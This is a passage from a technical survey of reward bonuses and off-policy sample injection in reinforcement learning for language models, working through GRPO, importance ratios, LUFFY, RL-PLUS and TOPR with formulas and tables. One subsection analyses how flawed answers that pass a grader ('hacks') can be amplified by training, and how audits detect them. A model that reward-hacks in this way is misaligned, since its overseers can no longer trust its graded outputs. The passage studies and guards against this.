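It is possible to work out what the bonus would be worth if the policy had to earn it on its own rollouts. Rewriting the imitation term as an average over the policy's answers gives an equivalent extra reward of

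$$b\,\frac{\mu(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

If the source writes an answer half the time and the policy writes it once in a thousand attempts, the equivalent reward is $500b$. Once the policy also writes it half the time, the reward falls to $b$. When the two distributions match everywhere, every answer earns $b$, so the bonus has no further effect. On its own, the bonus therefore pulls the policy towards the source's whole distribution, most strongly where the two differ most.

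Reinforcement learning has an older theory of extra rewards that are safe to add. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that an agent's best policy stays the same if the extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ has the form

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ is any function of the state, called the potential, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. Their motivation was a series of failures with other forms. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, recounts one of them. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. A difference of potentials takes back on the way out what it paid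 on the way in.

For tasks that end, the theorem holds only if the final state has zero potential. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up the extra rewards over an episode of $N$ steps. The intermediate potentials cancel, leaving $\gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$. The starting potential is the same whatever the agent does, but the final one depends on where the agent ends up, so a nonzero final potential can change which policy is best. In his counterexample, one end state has reward 0 and potential 1,000, and the other has reward 100 and potential 10. With shaping, the totals to compare are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so the state with no reward has the higher total whenever $\gamma$ exceeds $10/99$.

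A language model builds its answer from the prompt one token at a time. Under Grześ's condition, the extra rewards over a whole answer must add up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. A developer may reward promising intermediate steps as long as later penalties cancel those rewards by the end of the answer. A bonus for particular finished answers violates the condition, and so would a bonus for resembling the injected text, even though that bonus is a function of the answer itself. *Reward Shaping* (2023) observes that potential-based shaping leaves every advantage unchanged, whereas developers add a bonus to an injected sample in order to raise its advantage.

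Ng and colleagues proved that only bonuses that meet the condition preserve the best policy on every task, but a bonus that violates it can still preserve the best policy on a particular task. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *ProCredit*, with agents that complete errands across simulated phone applications. They reward each turn for the change in the share of acceptance checks that pass, and they deliberately leave the final potential above zero, so a failed attempt that passed more checks scores higher. With their scale of 0.5, every success scores 1.5 and every failure scores less than 0.5, so the best policies are unchanged on any task that the agent can solve.

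However, adding an attempt's final progress to its score did not reliably help. The 4-billion-parameter model completed 65.4% of ordinary test tasks with this addition, against 66.3% with plain GRPO. The full method, which also credits progress to the turn that made it, reached 71.5%. The agent could earn these rewards by its own actions.

If the grader gives only 0 or 1 and developers give the bonus only to injected answers that really are correct, the bonus favors some correct answers over others. The policy can end up writing everything in the source's style and still be right. The bonus can bias the policy against correctness itself only if the reward is graded, so that an injected answer can be acceptable but inferior, or if the grader makes mistakes.

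### A better answer and a worse one

The smallest example of the first case has two possible answers. The policy's own answer earns 1.0 and the injected one earns 0.8. Let $p$ be the policy's probability of writing the injected answer, and let the log-likelihood of that answer enter the objective with total weight $\lambda$, which includes the bonus and whatever else favours the sample. The policy then maximises

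$$J(p) = 1.0\,(1-p) + 0.8\,p + \lambda \log p = 1 - 0.2\,p + \lambda \log p.$$

The derivative, $-0.2 + \lambda/p$, is zero at $p = 5\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the policy settles on writing the worse answer half the time, even though all of its own comparisons favour the better one. When $\lambda$ is 0.2 or more, the derivative is never negative, and the policy converges to always writing the worse answer.

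Mean-centred GRPO allows $\lambda$ to be translated into a bonus. With seven rollouts, one injected answer and no importance ratio, averaging the update over the rollouts shows that the policy settles at $p = (b-0.2)/1.2$, limited to the range 0 to 1.

| Probability of the worse answer | Weight $\lambda$ | Bonus $b$ in a mean-centred group of eight | Average graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 or less | 1.00 |
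| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 1.1 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.2 or more | 1.4 or more | 0.80 |

A bonus smaller than the gap between the two rewards does no lasting harm here, because the injected answer still scores below the policy's usual answer and gets a negative advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps that threshold, but makes the advantage jump there instead of increasing gradually from zero. If all seven rollouts give the better answer, a bonus of 0.19 gives the injected answer an advantage of −2.65, and a bonus of 0.21 gives it +2.65.

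Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, prove a more general version of the problem. They call an update consistent if it leaves the best policy unchanged. For a broad class of updates on data from a fixed source, they show that consistency requires the importance ratio of the whole answer at the best policy, unless the objective also penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model. With that penalty, an update can be consistent without the ratio. At the best policy, reward minus penalty is the same for every answer, so subtracting the group mean makes every advantage zero, wherever the answers came from. A source-based bonus prevents this by making the injected answers' advantages positive at the best policy, where they should be zero.

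Setting $\lambda$ to zero removes the bias from the objective, but the policy may take a long time to recover. The gradient on the log-odds of the worse answer is then $-0.2\,p(1-p)$, which shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 1. Getting back to even odds takes about 8 times as long from $p = 0.99$ as from 0.9, and about 76 times as long from 0.999. In practice, most of the delay is spent waiting for the better answer to appear. A group of eight rollouts contains it 57% of the time at $p = 0.9$ but only 0.8% of the time at $p = 0.999$. When it appears only once in a group, standardisation gives it the full +2.65 advantage despite the small difference in reward, so each rare appearance has a large effect on the update. A decaying bonus therefore works best if it reaches zero while the policy still produces alternatives.

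In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) simulated a policy with the same two reward values and a third group of answers that earn −1. The simulation used exact gradients and no injected samples. When the policy started with a much higher probability for the 0.8 answer, it concentrated on that answer and stalled there before moving to the best one. Such a plateau can therefore occur without a bonus, and a bonus on the 0.8 answer would make it worse.

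### What the policy copies

The imitation term weights every token of the injected answer equally. A developer who injects a proof because its last line is right also trains the policy on the notation, the layout, the opening remarks, an abandoned approach in the middle and the end-of-text marker, none of which the grader judged. If the source usually writes long answers, the policy learns to continue where it would previously have stopped.

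Length also affects how much weight the injected answer gets. Some implementations average the loss over all the tokens in a group instead of averaging within each answer first. If seven rollouts have 500 tokens each and the injected answer has 4,000, it accounts for 53% of the tokens. That is more than four times the one-eighth share it would have if every answer were weighted equally, and the bonus then multiplies this larger share.

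Wu and colleagues provide indirect evidence that plain imitation is indiscriminate. They compared token probabilities before and after training and found that SFT pushed them uniformly towards the training set, whereas their reweighted loss raised some and lowered others. The reweighted loss also left more tokens weakly fitted, which they interpret as useful regularisation. They did not measure style or length, and no published experiment seems to have isolated how much a bonus transfers either one.

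The policy learns errors in the source's reasoning in the same way. A grader that checks only the final number passes a solution with two mistakes that cancel out, and the bonus then reinforces both. Training on the policy's own rollouts can also reinforce mistakes, but only ones the policy already makes, whereas an injected sample can teach it new ones.

### When the grader passes a flawed correction

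In the two-answer example, the grader scored the injected answer lower. Now suppose it gives both answers 1.0, although the injected one is wrong. The objective becomes $1 + \lambda \log p$, which increases all the way to $p = 1$ for any positive $\lambda$. Removing $\lambda$ afterwards does not reverse this, because the grader still scores both answers equally.

This result requires the bonus. Without it, the injected flawed answer's advantage in a mean-centred group falls to zero once all the policy's own rollouts pass. With the bonus, the advantage stays positive, so training keeps shifting the policy toward the flawed answer and away from correct answers that earn the same grade.

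Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed what happens next under ordinary training, in which the policy writes all the samples itself. They assume a grader that passes every correct answer and some incorrect ones, which they call hacks. If $q$ is the share of hacks among the answers that pass, then $q$ grows exactly when

$$(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G)\cdot(\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N) + q\,\lVert \bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G \rVert^2 > 0.$$

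Here $\bar{s}_H$, $\bar{s}_G$ and $\bar{s}_N$ are the directions in weight space that make hacks, correct answers and rejected answers more likely. The first product is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct ones. It can be negative, in which case learning the task makes hacks less common. The second part is never negative and increases with $q$, so hacks that are already common tend to become more common.

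Rewarding a flawed correction raises $q$ directly, so it could push a policy past the point where the second part outweighs the first. Ordinary rewards would then spread the error without further injection. This is an inference from the inequality, which holds for exact gradients at one moment in training. Moya and colleagues did not inject samples, but they cite a finding by Khalifa and colleagues that reinforcement learning can amplify hacks that a model learned in earlier fine-tuning, a similar sequence of imitation followed by reward.

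Moya and colleagues prove that a training run's complete record of prompts, answers, grades and gradients has the same distribution whether or not some passing answers are wrong, because the grader gives identical feedback in both cases. Detecting wrong answers that pass therefore requires outside information, such as human audits of a sample of passing answers. In experiments with simple simulated policies and with a language model, a correction built from partial audits reduced hacks and raised correctness. Injected samples are comparatively easy to audit because there may be only one in a group of eight answers, and demonstrations from a fixed dataset can be checked before training begins.

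### Reward errors that help

However, an inaccurate reward is not necessarily worse for training. Shang and colleagues prove that some reward errors speed up learning of the true objective when a simple softmax policy follows the exact policy gradient on a single prompt with a finite list of answers.

Wrongly giving a mediocre answer a low reward can help training. The theorem that shows this assumes one best answer, one mediocre answer that scores above the policy's initial average, and other answers that score below it. It also assumes that the answers share no features, so that training on one does not directly raise another. If the best answer starts out sufficiently improbable, the accurate reward first draws the policy to the mediocre answer and keeps it there for a time. Scoring the mediocre answer as the worst possible avoids this delay, and the time saved grows without limit as the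 best answer's initial probability falls.

A bonus also lowers the advantage of the policy's mediocre rollouts, but under mean-centring it lowers the advantage of all the other rollouts by the same amount, so the change has no effect on average. The theorem therefore does not explain why a bonus would help. Injection can still get a policy past a mediocre answer more directly, because the imitation term raises the log-odds of the injected answer at a rate that does not depend on how improbable that answer is. This helps if the injected answer is the best one available, but if it is mediocre, the policy moves to the point where Shang and colleagues show it can stall.

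They also describe two kinds of reward error that do little harm, but neither does much to make a bonus safe. One is a mistaken reward that stays below the policy's initial average reward. If a wrong injected answer is graded 0, its bonus must be smaller than the average reward on the prompt to meet this condition. When every rollout on a prompt fails, that average is zero, so any positive bonus exceeds it.

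The other is a mistaken reward on answers that the policy hardly ever writes. The proof relies on each answer's contribution to the true gradient being proportional to its own probability. It also requires that probability to be very low. The permitted probability shrinks exponentially with training time, and with features of length 1, a reward error of 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, it is already below one in a million after one unit of time. Injection without an importance ratio removes the proportionality, because the developer supplies the improbable answer in every batch and its gradient is not scaled down by its probability.

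Shang and colleagues tested one consequence of the theory by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that imposed two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only if both were met. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, the partial reward could lead it to learn only that one, while the stricter reward could teach both. When the two were about equally likely to be met at the start, both versions tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where the partial reward succeeded and the strict one failed, so initial probability does not fully predict the outcome. The experiment did not include corrected answers that fix only the easier of two faults, but such an answer would earn the same partial credit, and a bonus would raise its reward further.

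## Off-policy drift and unstable training

Injected samples can make training unstable, which is a separate problem from a biased objective, since a biased objective can still train smoothly. The policy's entropy can drop to almost nothing, its outputs can turn chaotic, or its accuracy can collapse partway through a run. This happens because the policy would rarely write the injected text itself. The mismatch between the policy and the injected text can also grow if developers keep reusing stored answers while the weights change.

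Two studies in this section inject expert answers and weight their tokens in different ways. Two others train on a policy's own older answers and shift the baseline, which has the same effect as adding a bonus to each answer's reward. None of the experiments adds an explicit bonus to the reward for an expert's answer.

### What to divide by

The numerator of an injected token's importance ratio is the policy's current probability for that token. For the denominator, developers can use the source's true probability, the number 1, or the probability the policy gave the token when the batch began (the old policy's probability). The table shows the ratio for two tokens at the start of a batch.

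| Denominator | Expert 80%, policy 1% | Expert 0.1%, policy 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's true probability | 0.0125 | 500 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Old policy's probability | 1 | 1 |

The average update is correct only if the ratios use the expert's true probabilities and the developer multiplies the ratios of all the tokens together. That product varies enormously. Over 500 tokens, the weight is about $10^{-11}$ if the policy gives each token 5% less probability than the expert did, and about $4 \times 10^{10}$ if it gives each token 5% more. Using a separate ratio for each token avoids the product but biases the update, because it ignores how rarely the policy would have reached that point in the expert's text. For an answer with a positive advantage, clipping removes the gradient from tokens with large ratios, such as the one with a ratio of 500, and doesn't affect tokens with small ratios.

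Setting the ratio's denominator to 1 keeps every ratio between 0 and 1, so no single token can dominate the update. However, 1 is the correct value only for a source that always writes the same text. Because the ratio can never exceed the upper clipping limit of 1.2, tokens in a correct answer never lose their gradient to clipping, but tokens in a wrong answer do whenever the policy gives them a probability below 80%.

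Dividing by the old policy's probability treats the injected answer as if the policy had written it. The ratio starts at 1, which keeps variance low but turns the update into the imitation loss derived earlier, weighted by the advantage. Clipping then holds back the tokens the policy most needs to learn. With a clip range of 0.2, a token that starts at 1% probability loses its gradient once it passes 1.2%, while a token that starts above about 83% can never reach the limit because its probability cannot exceed 100%.

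*RL-PLUS* (Dong, Jiang et al., 2025) compared two of these choices by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with external answers and averaging its scores on six mathematics benchmarks. Dividing by the old policy's probability gave 41.7%, and dividing by 1 gave 44.6%. GRPO without external answers scored 45.5%, so injecting correct answers with either ratio lowered the average score.

### LUFFY and policy shaping

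Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, divide by 1 and then adjust the resulting weights. Their method, LUFFY, puts seven of the policy's rollouts and one solution by DeepSeek-R1 in each group. The training set has the 45,000 problems that remained after they discarded R1 solutions that were wrong or longer than 8,192 tokens. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no bonus for the injected solution.

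Their formula for the advantage divides by the group's standard deviation, but they removed that division in all their experiments. The advantages are therefore the mean-centred ones worked out earlier, and imitation stops on a problem once all seven rollouts succeed. They also removed clipping for injected answers. This changes nothing as long as those answers are correct, because their ratios stay below the upper limit.

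Yan and colleagues call the version without further adjustment Mixed-Policy GRPO. Its policy improved quickly at first, but entropy fell much faster than in ordinary training, and accuracy soon levelled off until ordinary GRPO caught up. They attribute this to the ratio, which concentrates the gradient on expert tokens to which the policy already assigns high probability. This leaves little for the unlikely tokens, which may carry the reasoning the policy has yet to learn.

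Their remedy, policy shaping, replaces the ratio $x$ with

$$f(x) = \frac{x}{x + 0.1}.$$

Shaping changes the gradient on a token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. For a token with probability $\pi$ and advantage 1, this gradient is $\pi(1-\pi)$ with the plain ratio and $0.1\,\pi(1-\pi)/(\pi+0.1)^2$ with shaping. An imitation loss without a ratio gives $1-\pi$.

| Token probability | Plain ratio | Shaping | No ratio |
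|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.082 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.225 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.069 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.1 |

With the plain ratio, a token at 90% gets nine times the gradient of a token at 1%. With shaping, it gets one ninth as much. Dropping the ratio, which amounts to plain imitation, gives it about one tenth as much, so for these two tokens shaping is much like plain imitation at a twelfth of the strength. The two methods differ more for very unlikely tokens. Under shaping, the gradient peaks at a probability of about 8% and shrinks as the probability falls further, so a token at 0.1% gets only a small gradient, while under plain imitation it gets almost the maximum.

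A bonus can't correct this imbalance, because it multiplies the gradient of every token in the answer by the same factor, which is $1+b$ in a mean-centred all-fail group. A bonus of about 7.3 would raise the gradient of the 1% token from 0.0099 to 0.082, the value it gets under shaping, but would also raise the gradient of the 90% token to 0.74, about 80 times its value under shaping. If Yan and colleagues are right about the cause, combining a large bonus with the plain ratio should make entropy fall faster, though nobody seems to have tested this.

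Their ablation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B separates the parts of the method. "No clipping" here means that they also removed clipping from the policy's own rollouts.

| Training | Average on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 45.5% |
| Ordinary GRPO, shaping | 42.0% |
| Ordinary GRPO, no clipping | 44.9% |
| Injection | 44.4% |
| Injection, shaping | 47.8% |
| Injection, shaping, no clipping | 50.1% |

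The figure for injection alone is close to the 44.6% that Dong and colleagues found with the same denominator. Shaping adds 3.4 points. Removing the clipping on the policy's own rollouts accounts for half of LUFFY's 4.6-point lead over ordinary GRPO, but it does not help without injection. Yan and colleagues observed that more tokens hit the clipping limit in LUFFY than in ordinary training. Learning from an injected answer evidently moves the policy far enough that its own recent rollouts become noticeably off-policy too.

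The constant 0.1 gave the highest accuracy of the five values tested between 0.05 and 0.5, and accuracy fell noticeably on either side. Its 50.1% in that comparison matches the main reported result, so the constant appears to have been chosen using the test benchmarks, and the true advantage is probably somewhat smaller than reported.

Other measurements support the entropy explanation. Ordinary GRPO's entropy was close to zero after about 200 steps, while LUFFY's stayed higher throughout and sometimes rose. On a harder set of problems, the training reward of LLaMA-3.1-8B collapsed to zero under ordinary GRPO but rose steadily under LUFFY. These runs used no bonus, so LUFFY's success is evidence for injection and shaping.

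With shaping, the LUFFY policy still picked up much of R1's style, although only one answer in eight was injected and there was no bonus. Yan and colleagues compared each model's wording with R1's on 1,000 held-out problems using BLEU, which scores overlapping word sequences from 0 to 100. Ordinary GRPO scored 8.8, LUFFY 44.8 and supervised fine-tuning 57.5.

The average score fell to 40.1% when Yan and colleagues trained on seven rollouts with GRPO and on the expert's solution with an ordinary supervised loss. The model's answers grew longer than the demonstrations, and training took 133 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 77 for LUFFY. This experiment is their closest to a permanent source-based bonus, because the supervised loss keeps training the policy to imitate the expert even after the policy solves the problem. LUFFY stops doing this once all seven rollouts succeed.

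The theory behind LUFFY gives weaker support than the experiments. Yan and colleagues prove an upper bound on the smallest expected squared length of the gradient over $K$ steps. The bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$ if the importance weights stay between fixed limits, and it is proportional to the square root of the ratio of the upper limit to the lower one. With a denominator of 1, a token's weight is its probability, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. For weights between 0.0001 and 1, the bound is 100 times looser than for equal weights. Their argument that shaping reduces variance also assumes that the importance weights average 1, which is true when the denominator is the true source probability but generally not when it is 1.

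### RL-PLUS and the opposite failure

Dong and colleagues instead saw the policy's entropy explode when they added external answers directly to the rollouts, and its answers became long, chaotic and mostly wrong. The gradients in the table could explain both results. Dividing by 1 strengthens tokens that are already likely, which narrows the policy. Dividing by the old policy's probability pushes hardest on unlikely tokens, which moves probability onto text that the policy has not yet learned to continue. Neither paper tests this conjecture.

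RL-PLUS, the method that Dong and colleagues propose, treats an external answer as if it came from an even mixture of the source $\mu$ and the old policy. The ratio for each token becomes

$$\rho_t = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta}{\mu + \pi_{\text{old}}}.$$

Because the old policy's probability is part of the denominator, the ratio cannot exceed 2 at the start of a batch. The token with an exact ratio of 500 in the first table gets just under 2. However, small ratios come out too large. The token with an exact ratio of 0.0125 gets about 0.025, twice the correct value. Mixture weights are exact only if the samples come from both distributions in equal numbers, but Dong and colleagues apply them only to external answers.

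The source's probability is usually unknown, so RL-PLUS estimates it as the average of the old policy's probability and a uniform probability. RL-PLUS proves that this average has the smallest expected squared error under a simple model in which the old policy and a uniform distribution are equally likely to be the source. If the uniform probability is spread over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, it is negligible for all but the least likely tokens, and the ratio for all other tokens is about 4/3. That would make RL-PLUS nearly the same as dividing by the old policy's probability, with a larger step.

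Yet using the estimated source probability alone as the denominator raised the average score from 41.7% to 47.5%. Either the uniform part is larger than that in practice, or the runs differed in some other way, such as clipping, which RL-PLUS leaves out.

RL-PLUS also multiplies the advantage of each external token by $(1-\pi)^\gamma$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability under the policy and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the method favours unlikely tokens. With $\gamma = 1$, a token with a probability of 1% keeps 99% of its advantage, and one with a probability of 90% keeps 10%. This factor acts as an implicit bonus for unlikely tokens, which a bonus on the whole answer cannot reproduce. The full method scored 53.4%, against 50.9% without this factor and 50.1% for LUFFY.

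Dong and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than ten times the usual number of steps. Its entropy settled above zero while its test score kept rising. The scores they list for LUFFY and plain GRPO match those published by Yan and colleagues on every benchmark, so Dong and colleagues probably took them from that paper. Differences in set-up may therefore account for part of the gap between their method and LUFFY.

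### A bonus as a lower baseline

So far the case for a bonus looks poor, because weighting the tokens does something useful that a bonus can't. The best argument for a bonus concerns the baseline. For an injected answer with reward $r$ and a fixed baseline $m$,

$$(r + b) - m = r - (m - b).$$

Adding a bonus of $b$ to the reward for injected answers is the same as lowering their baseline by $b$. The choice of baseline has no effect on the average update when samples come from the policy itself, but with off-policy samples it can determine whether training collapses.

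*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak et al., 2025) analyses training on answers from a fixed source $\mu$ with a baseline $V$ and no importance ratio. Its premise is that a policy should concentrate on another policy's successes, because it learns little from failures it might never have produced. Lowering the baseline does this by increasing the weight on good answers and reducing the push against bad ones.

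Their theorem covers a policy that chooses from a finite list of answers and has a separate adjustable score for each. It assumes exact average gradients and a source that gives every answer some probability. Let $V^\mu$ be the source's average reward. If $V$ is below $V^\mu$, the policy converges to

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\max\big(\mu(y)(r(y)-V) - \tau,\; 0\big)}{V^\mu - V},$$

where $\tau$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. This limit does not depend on the starting policy, and its average reward is at least the source's. If $V$ equals $V^\mu$, the policy keeps only the answer with the largest value of $\mu(y)(r(y)-V)$, or several if they tie. Above $V^\mu$ the limit depends on the starting policy, and it can be worse than the source.

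Suppose the source writes one correct answer 50% of the time, another correct answer 30% of the time and a wrong answer 20% of the time. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, its average reward is 0.8. A developer who uses this average as the baseline, as GRPO approximately does, and then adds a bonus of $b$ gets the following limits.

| Bonus $b$ | Baseline $V$ | First correct answer | Second correct answer | Wrong answer |
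|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| 1.8 | −1 | 55.6% | 33.3% | 11.1% |

Without a bonus, the policy stops producing a good answer that a small bonus would preserve. Once the bonus $b$ exceeds the source's average reward, the baseline is negative, so even the wrong answer has a positive advantage and the policy starts to copy the source's mistakes. As $b$ grows further, the policy approaches an exact copy of the source.

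Losing an alternative does no damage in this example because the remaining answer is correct, but it matters when training runs for several rounds, each using the latest policy as the new source. Arnal and colleagues prove that the average reward never falls from one round to the next if the baseline stays below the original source's average. Training reaches the best possible reward only if the baseline is below a second, lower threshold. A baseline above that threshold can eliminate the best answer before the policy has learned to prefer it, while a very low one slows progress.

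They tested this in a simulated choice among 100 options with random rewards, where the source's average reward was about 0.54. The policy kept many options when the baseline was just below that average, but only one once the baseline reached it. Repeating the training for 40 rounds did not broaden a policy that had already narrowed to one option.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH dataset, with eight answers per problem and rewards of +1 and −1. The answers came from an older copy of the model, which they refreshed every 250 steps. They set the baseline at the group mean plus a shift between −0.5 and +0.3. Accuracy improved as the shift approached zero from below, but at shifts of zero or more it eventually collapsed, sooner for larger shifts. In a separate comparison, all seven runs with no shift collapsed, while seven with a shift of −0.1 were more stable. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct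 behaved the same way.

A shift of −0.1 is the same as a bonus of 0.1 on every stale answer, or 0.05 if the rewards were 1 and 0. This is direct evidence that a small uniform bonus can prevent a collapse, but it covers only training on a policy's own older answers without an importance ratio or clipping. It is also a reason not to make the bonus larger than stability requires.

The case for a bonus is weaker when the injected samples are an expert's corrections. The theorem requires $m - b$ to be below $V^\mu$. If the developer injects only correct answers, $V^\mu$ is 1, and the baseline $m$ is already below 1 unless every rollout also succeeds, in which case there is nothing to learn. No bonus is needed to meet the condition. A lower baseline also loses its main benefit, which is to weaken the updates from failed samples, because the expert's data contains no failures.

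A bonus could matter for a source that is often wrong. If human or model-written corrections are right 40% of the time and the policy is right 70% of the time, a baseline of 0.7 is above the source's average reward, and only a bonus of more than 0.3 would raise that average above the baseline. But the theorem then guarantees only that the policy will be right at least 40% of the time. The policy's own rollouts in the same batch would train it towards better answers, but the theorem does not cover that mixture. So a bonus can make learning from a poor source stable, but it would usually be better to filter out the source's wrong answers.

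### Treating successes and failures differently

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) show in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* why training on off-policy failures is dangerous. An update that lowers the log-probability of a stored answer can keep lowering it indefinitely, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero. In ordinary training, the policy stops sampling an answer once it becomes improbable, so these updates stop. But a stored failure appears in every pass over the data, so the updates continue at full strength.

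TOPR, the method of Le Roux and colleagues, gives successful answers a weight of 1 however improbable they are, as in supervised fine-tuning. Failed answers get the importance ratio of the whole answer, capped at 1, so their weight falls toward zero as the policy becomes less likely to produce them. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective then has an upper limit, but has none if failures keep any minimum weight above zero.

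In the TOPR experiments, Llama 3 8B trained on its own earlier answers to GSM8K problems. REINFORCE without a ratio improved at first, then collapsed until most outputs were degenerate. PPO made little progress because most answers soon passed the clipping limits. TOPR kept improving, and an uncapped ratio did equally well under the default settings, which limit the size of each gradient. With a much looser limit and 60% failures in the data, the model trained with the uncapped ratio gave invalid or otherwise bad solutions 31% of the time, up from 12% before training.

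Giving successes full weight helped most when they were scarce. Le Roux and colleagues compared TOPR, which does this, with a version that also applied the capped ratio to successes. When failures greatly outnumbered successes, the updates against failures also lowered the probability of the correct answers, and only TOPR recovered. When successes were plentiful, the two methods did about equally well. A group of failed samples with one injected correct answer resembles the scarce case, which supports giving a rare correct answer a weight that does not shrink with its probability.

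Their results on the baseline seem to contradict those of Arnal and colleagues. With rewards of +1 and −1 and a share $p$ of successes in the data, a bonus of $b$ on every answer changes the effective share of successes to

$$\tilde{p} = \frac{p(1+b)}{1-(1-2p)\,b}.$$

TOPR's accuracy was highest when this effective share was 10–20%, and it fell markedly above 50%. If 10% of the stored answers are correct, the best bonus is therefore close to zero, and a bonus of 0.8 raises the effective share to 50%. If half of them are correct, any bonus raises the share above 50%. The best setting is then a penalty of 0.6 to 0.8, which raises the baseline, whereas a bonus lowers it.

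The two studies treat failures differently. Arnal and colleagues use no importance ratio, so only a lower baseline protects against endlessly pushing down the probability of stored failures. TOPR's capped ratio already provides that protection, so the policy can learn a great deal from failures. Le Roux and colleagues also prove that lowering the baseline pulls the policy towards the source of the data, as a bonus does, which limits how far the policy can improve on that data. For stale rollouts, a bonus is therefore a crude substitute for weighting the failures properly.

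It is less clear that giving successes full weight would work for an expert's text. TOPR's successes came from the same model, so few of their tokens were very improbable. The supervised loss that Yan and colleagues added to GRPO also gave the expert's tokens full weight, and it did worse than training without an expert. Le Roux and colleagues also expect numerical difficulties if the data comes from a different model.

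### Making the sample less foreign

All these methods leave the injected text unchanged and adjust its weight. Developers can also change the text so that the policy assigns it a higher probability, which reduces the problem before any weighting.

Zhang and colleagues do this by letting the policy rewrite an expert's solution, which they call expert-guided self-reformulation. The perplexity measurements described earlier support the approach, and the results were similar when the policy saw only the final answer. Small differences in perplexity become large differences in probability over a long text. For example, a 500-token answer is about $10^{62}$ times as probable at a perplexity of 1.5 as at a perplexity of 2.

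Self-reformulation also solves the problem of the unknown denominator. Because the policy wrote the text, the developer can record each token's probability with the help in the prompt, and there is no second tokeniser to reconcile. Dividing the token's probability given the bare prompt by this recorded value gives a true importance ratio. Very large ratios are rare, because the policy seldom samples tokens that are improbable with the help in the prompt. Ratios are still very small where the help made a token much more likely. A token with a probability of 90% with the solution in the prompt and 5% without it has a ratio of 0.056, so the crucial step can still receive very little gradient.

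Zhang and colleagues report that self-reformulation combined with a new ordering of the training problems improved accuracy by 10 points on AIME 2024 and 16.6 points on AIME 2025, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B. Each competition has 30 problems, so these gains amount to about three and five problems. The combined figures do not show how much of the improvement came from the rewritten solutions. Zhang and colleagues also warn that treating an expert's text as the policy's own can reduce performance on complex problems, which agrees with the 41.7% that Dong and colleagues measured for that approach.

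Partial correction keeps the correct beginning of a failed rollout and has a teacher rewrite the rest from the first error. If the policy's first 700 tokens are kept and the teacher adds 300, the teacher wrote only 30% of the corrected answer. The policy's 700 tokens have recorded probabilities, so the usual ratio and clipping work for them. A developer can reduce the teacher's share further by having it write only the corrected step and letting the policy write what follows. The policy's continuation may still be less likely than an ordinary rollout, as Zhong and colleagues found for text that follows an expert's opening.

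If the failed original stays in the group, the beginning it shares with the corrected copy receives updates from both samples. In a mean-centred group with seven failures and one corrected copy, the beginning gets +0.875 from the copy and −0.125 from the original, a net +0.75 for text the policy already writes. If a developer trains only on the corrected part of the copy, the update lowers the probability of the sound steps in the beginning unless the beginning of the original is also left out. The policy then becomes less likely to reach the point where the correction applies.

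A bonus on the corrected copy strengthens the first of these effects. With $b = 1$, the net push on the shared beginning doubles to +1.5, and none of the increase teaches the policy about its error. Weighting only the teacher's tokens more heavily would emphasize the part of the answer that changed. It would also concentrate the update on the text the policy is least likely to produce, so a developer would still need shaping or a similar limit to keep training stable.

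## Bonuses for corrections the model writes itself

Language models can often correct a failed answer when given a critique of it, and sometimes when just given a second try. Developers can train on the correction in two ways. They can remove the failed answer and the critique from the prompt and train on the correction as if the model had written it from the original prompt alone, which makes it an injected sample. Or they can leave the failed answer in the prompt and train the policy to revise it. The correction is then an ordinary rollout for a longer prompt, so there is no off-policy mismatch.

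Of the methods below, Critique-GRPO injects corrections but gives them no explicit bonus. SCoRe and CoCoS explicitly reward the policy for improving on its first attempt, but they don't inject corrections. None of the experiments covered here combines injected corrections with an explicit reward for improvement.

### Refinements injected into the group

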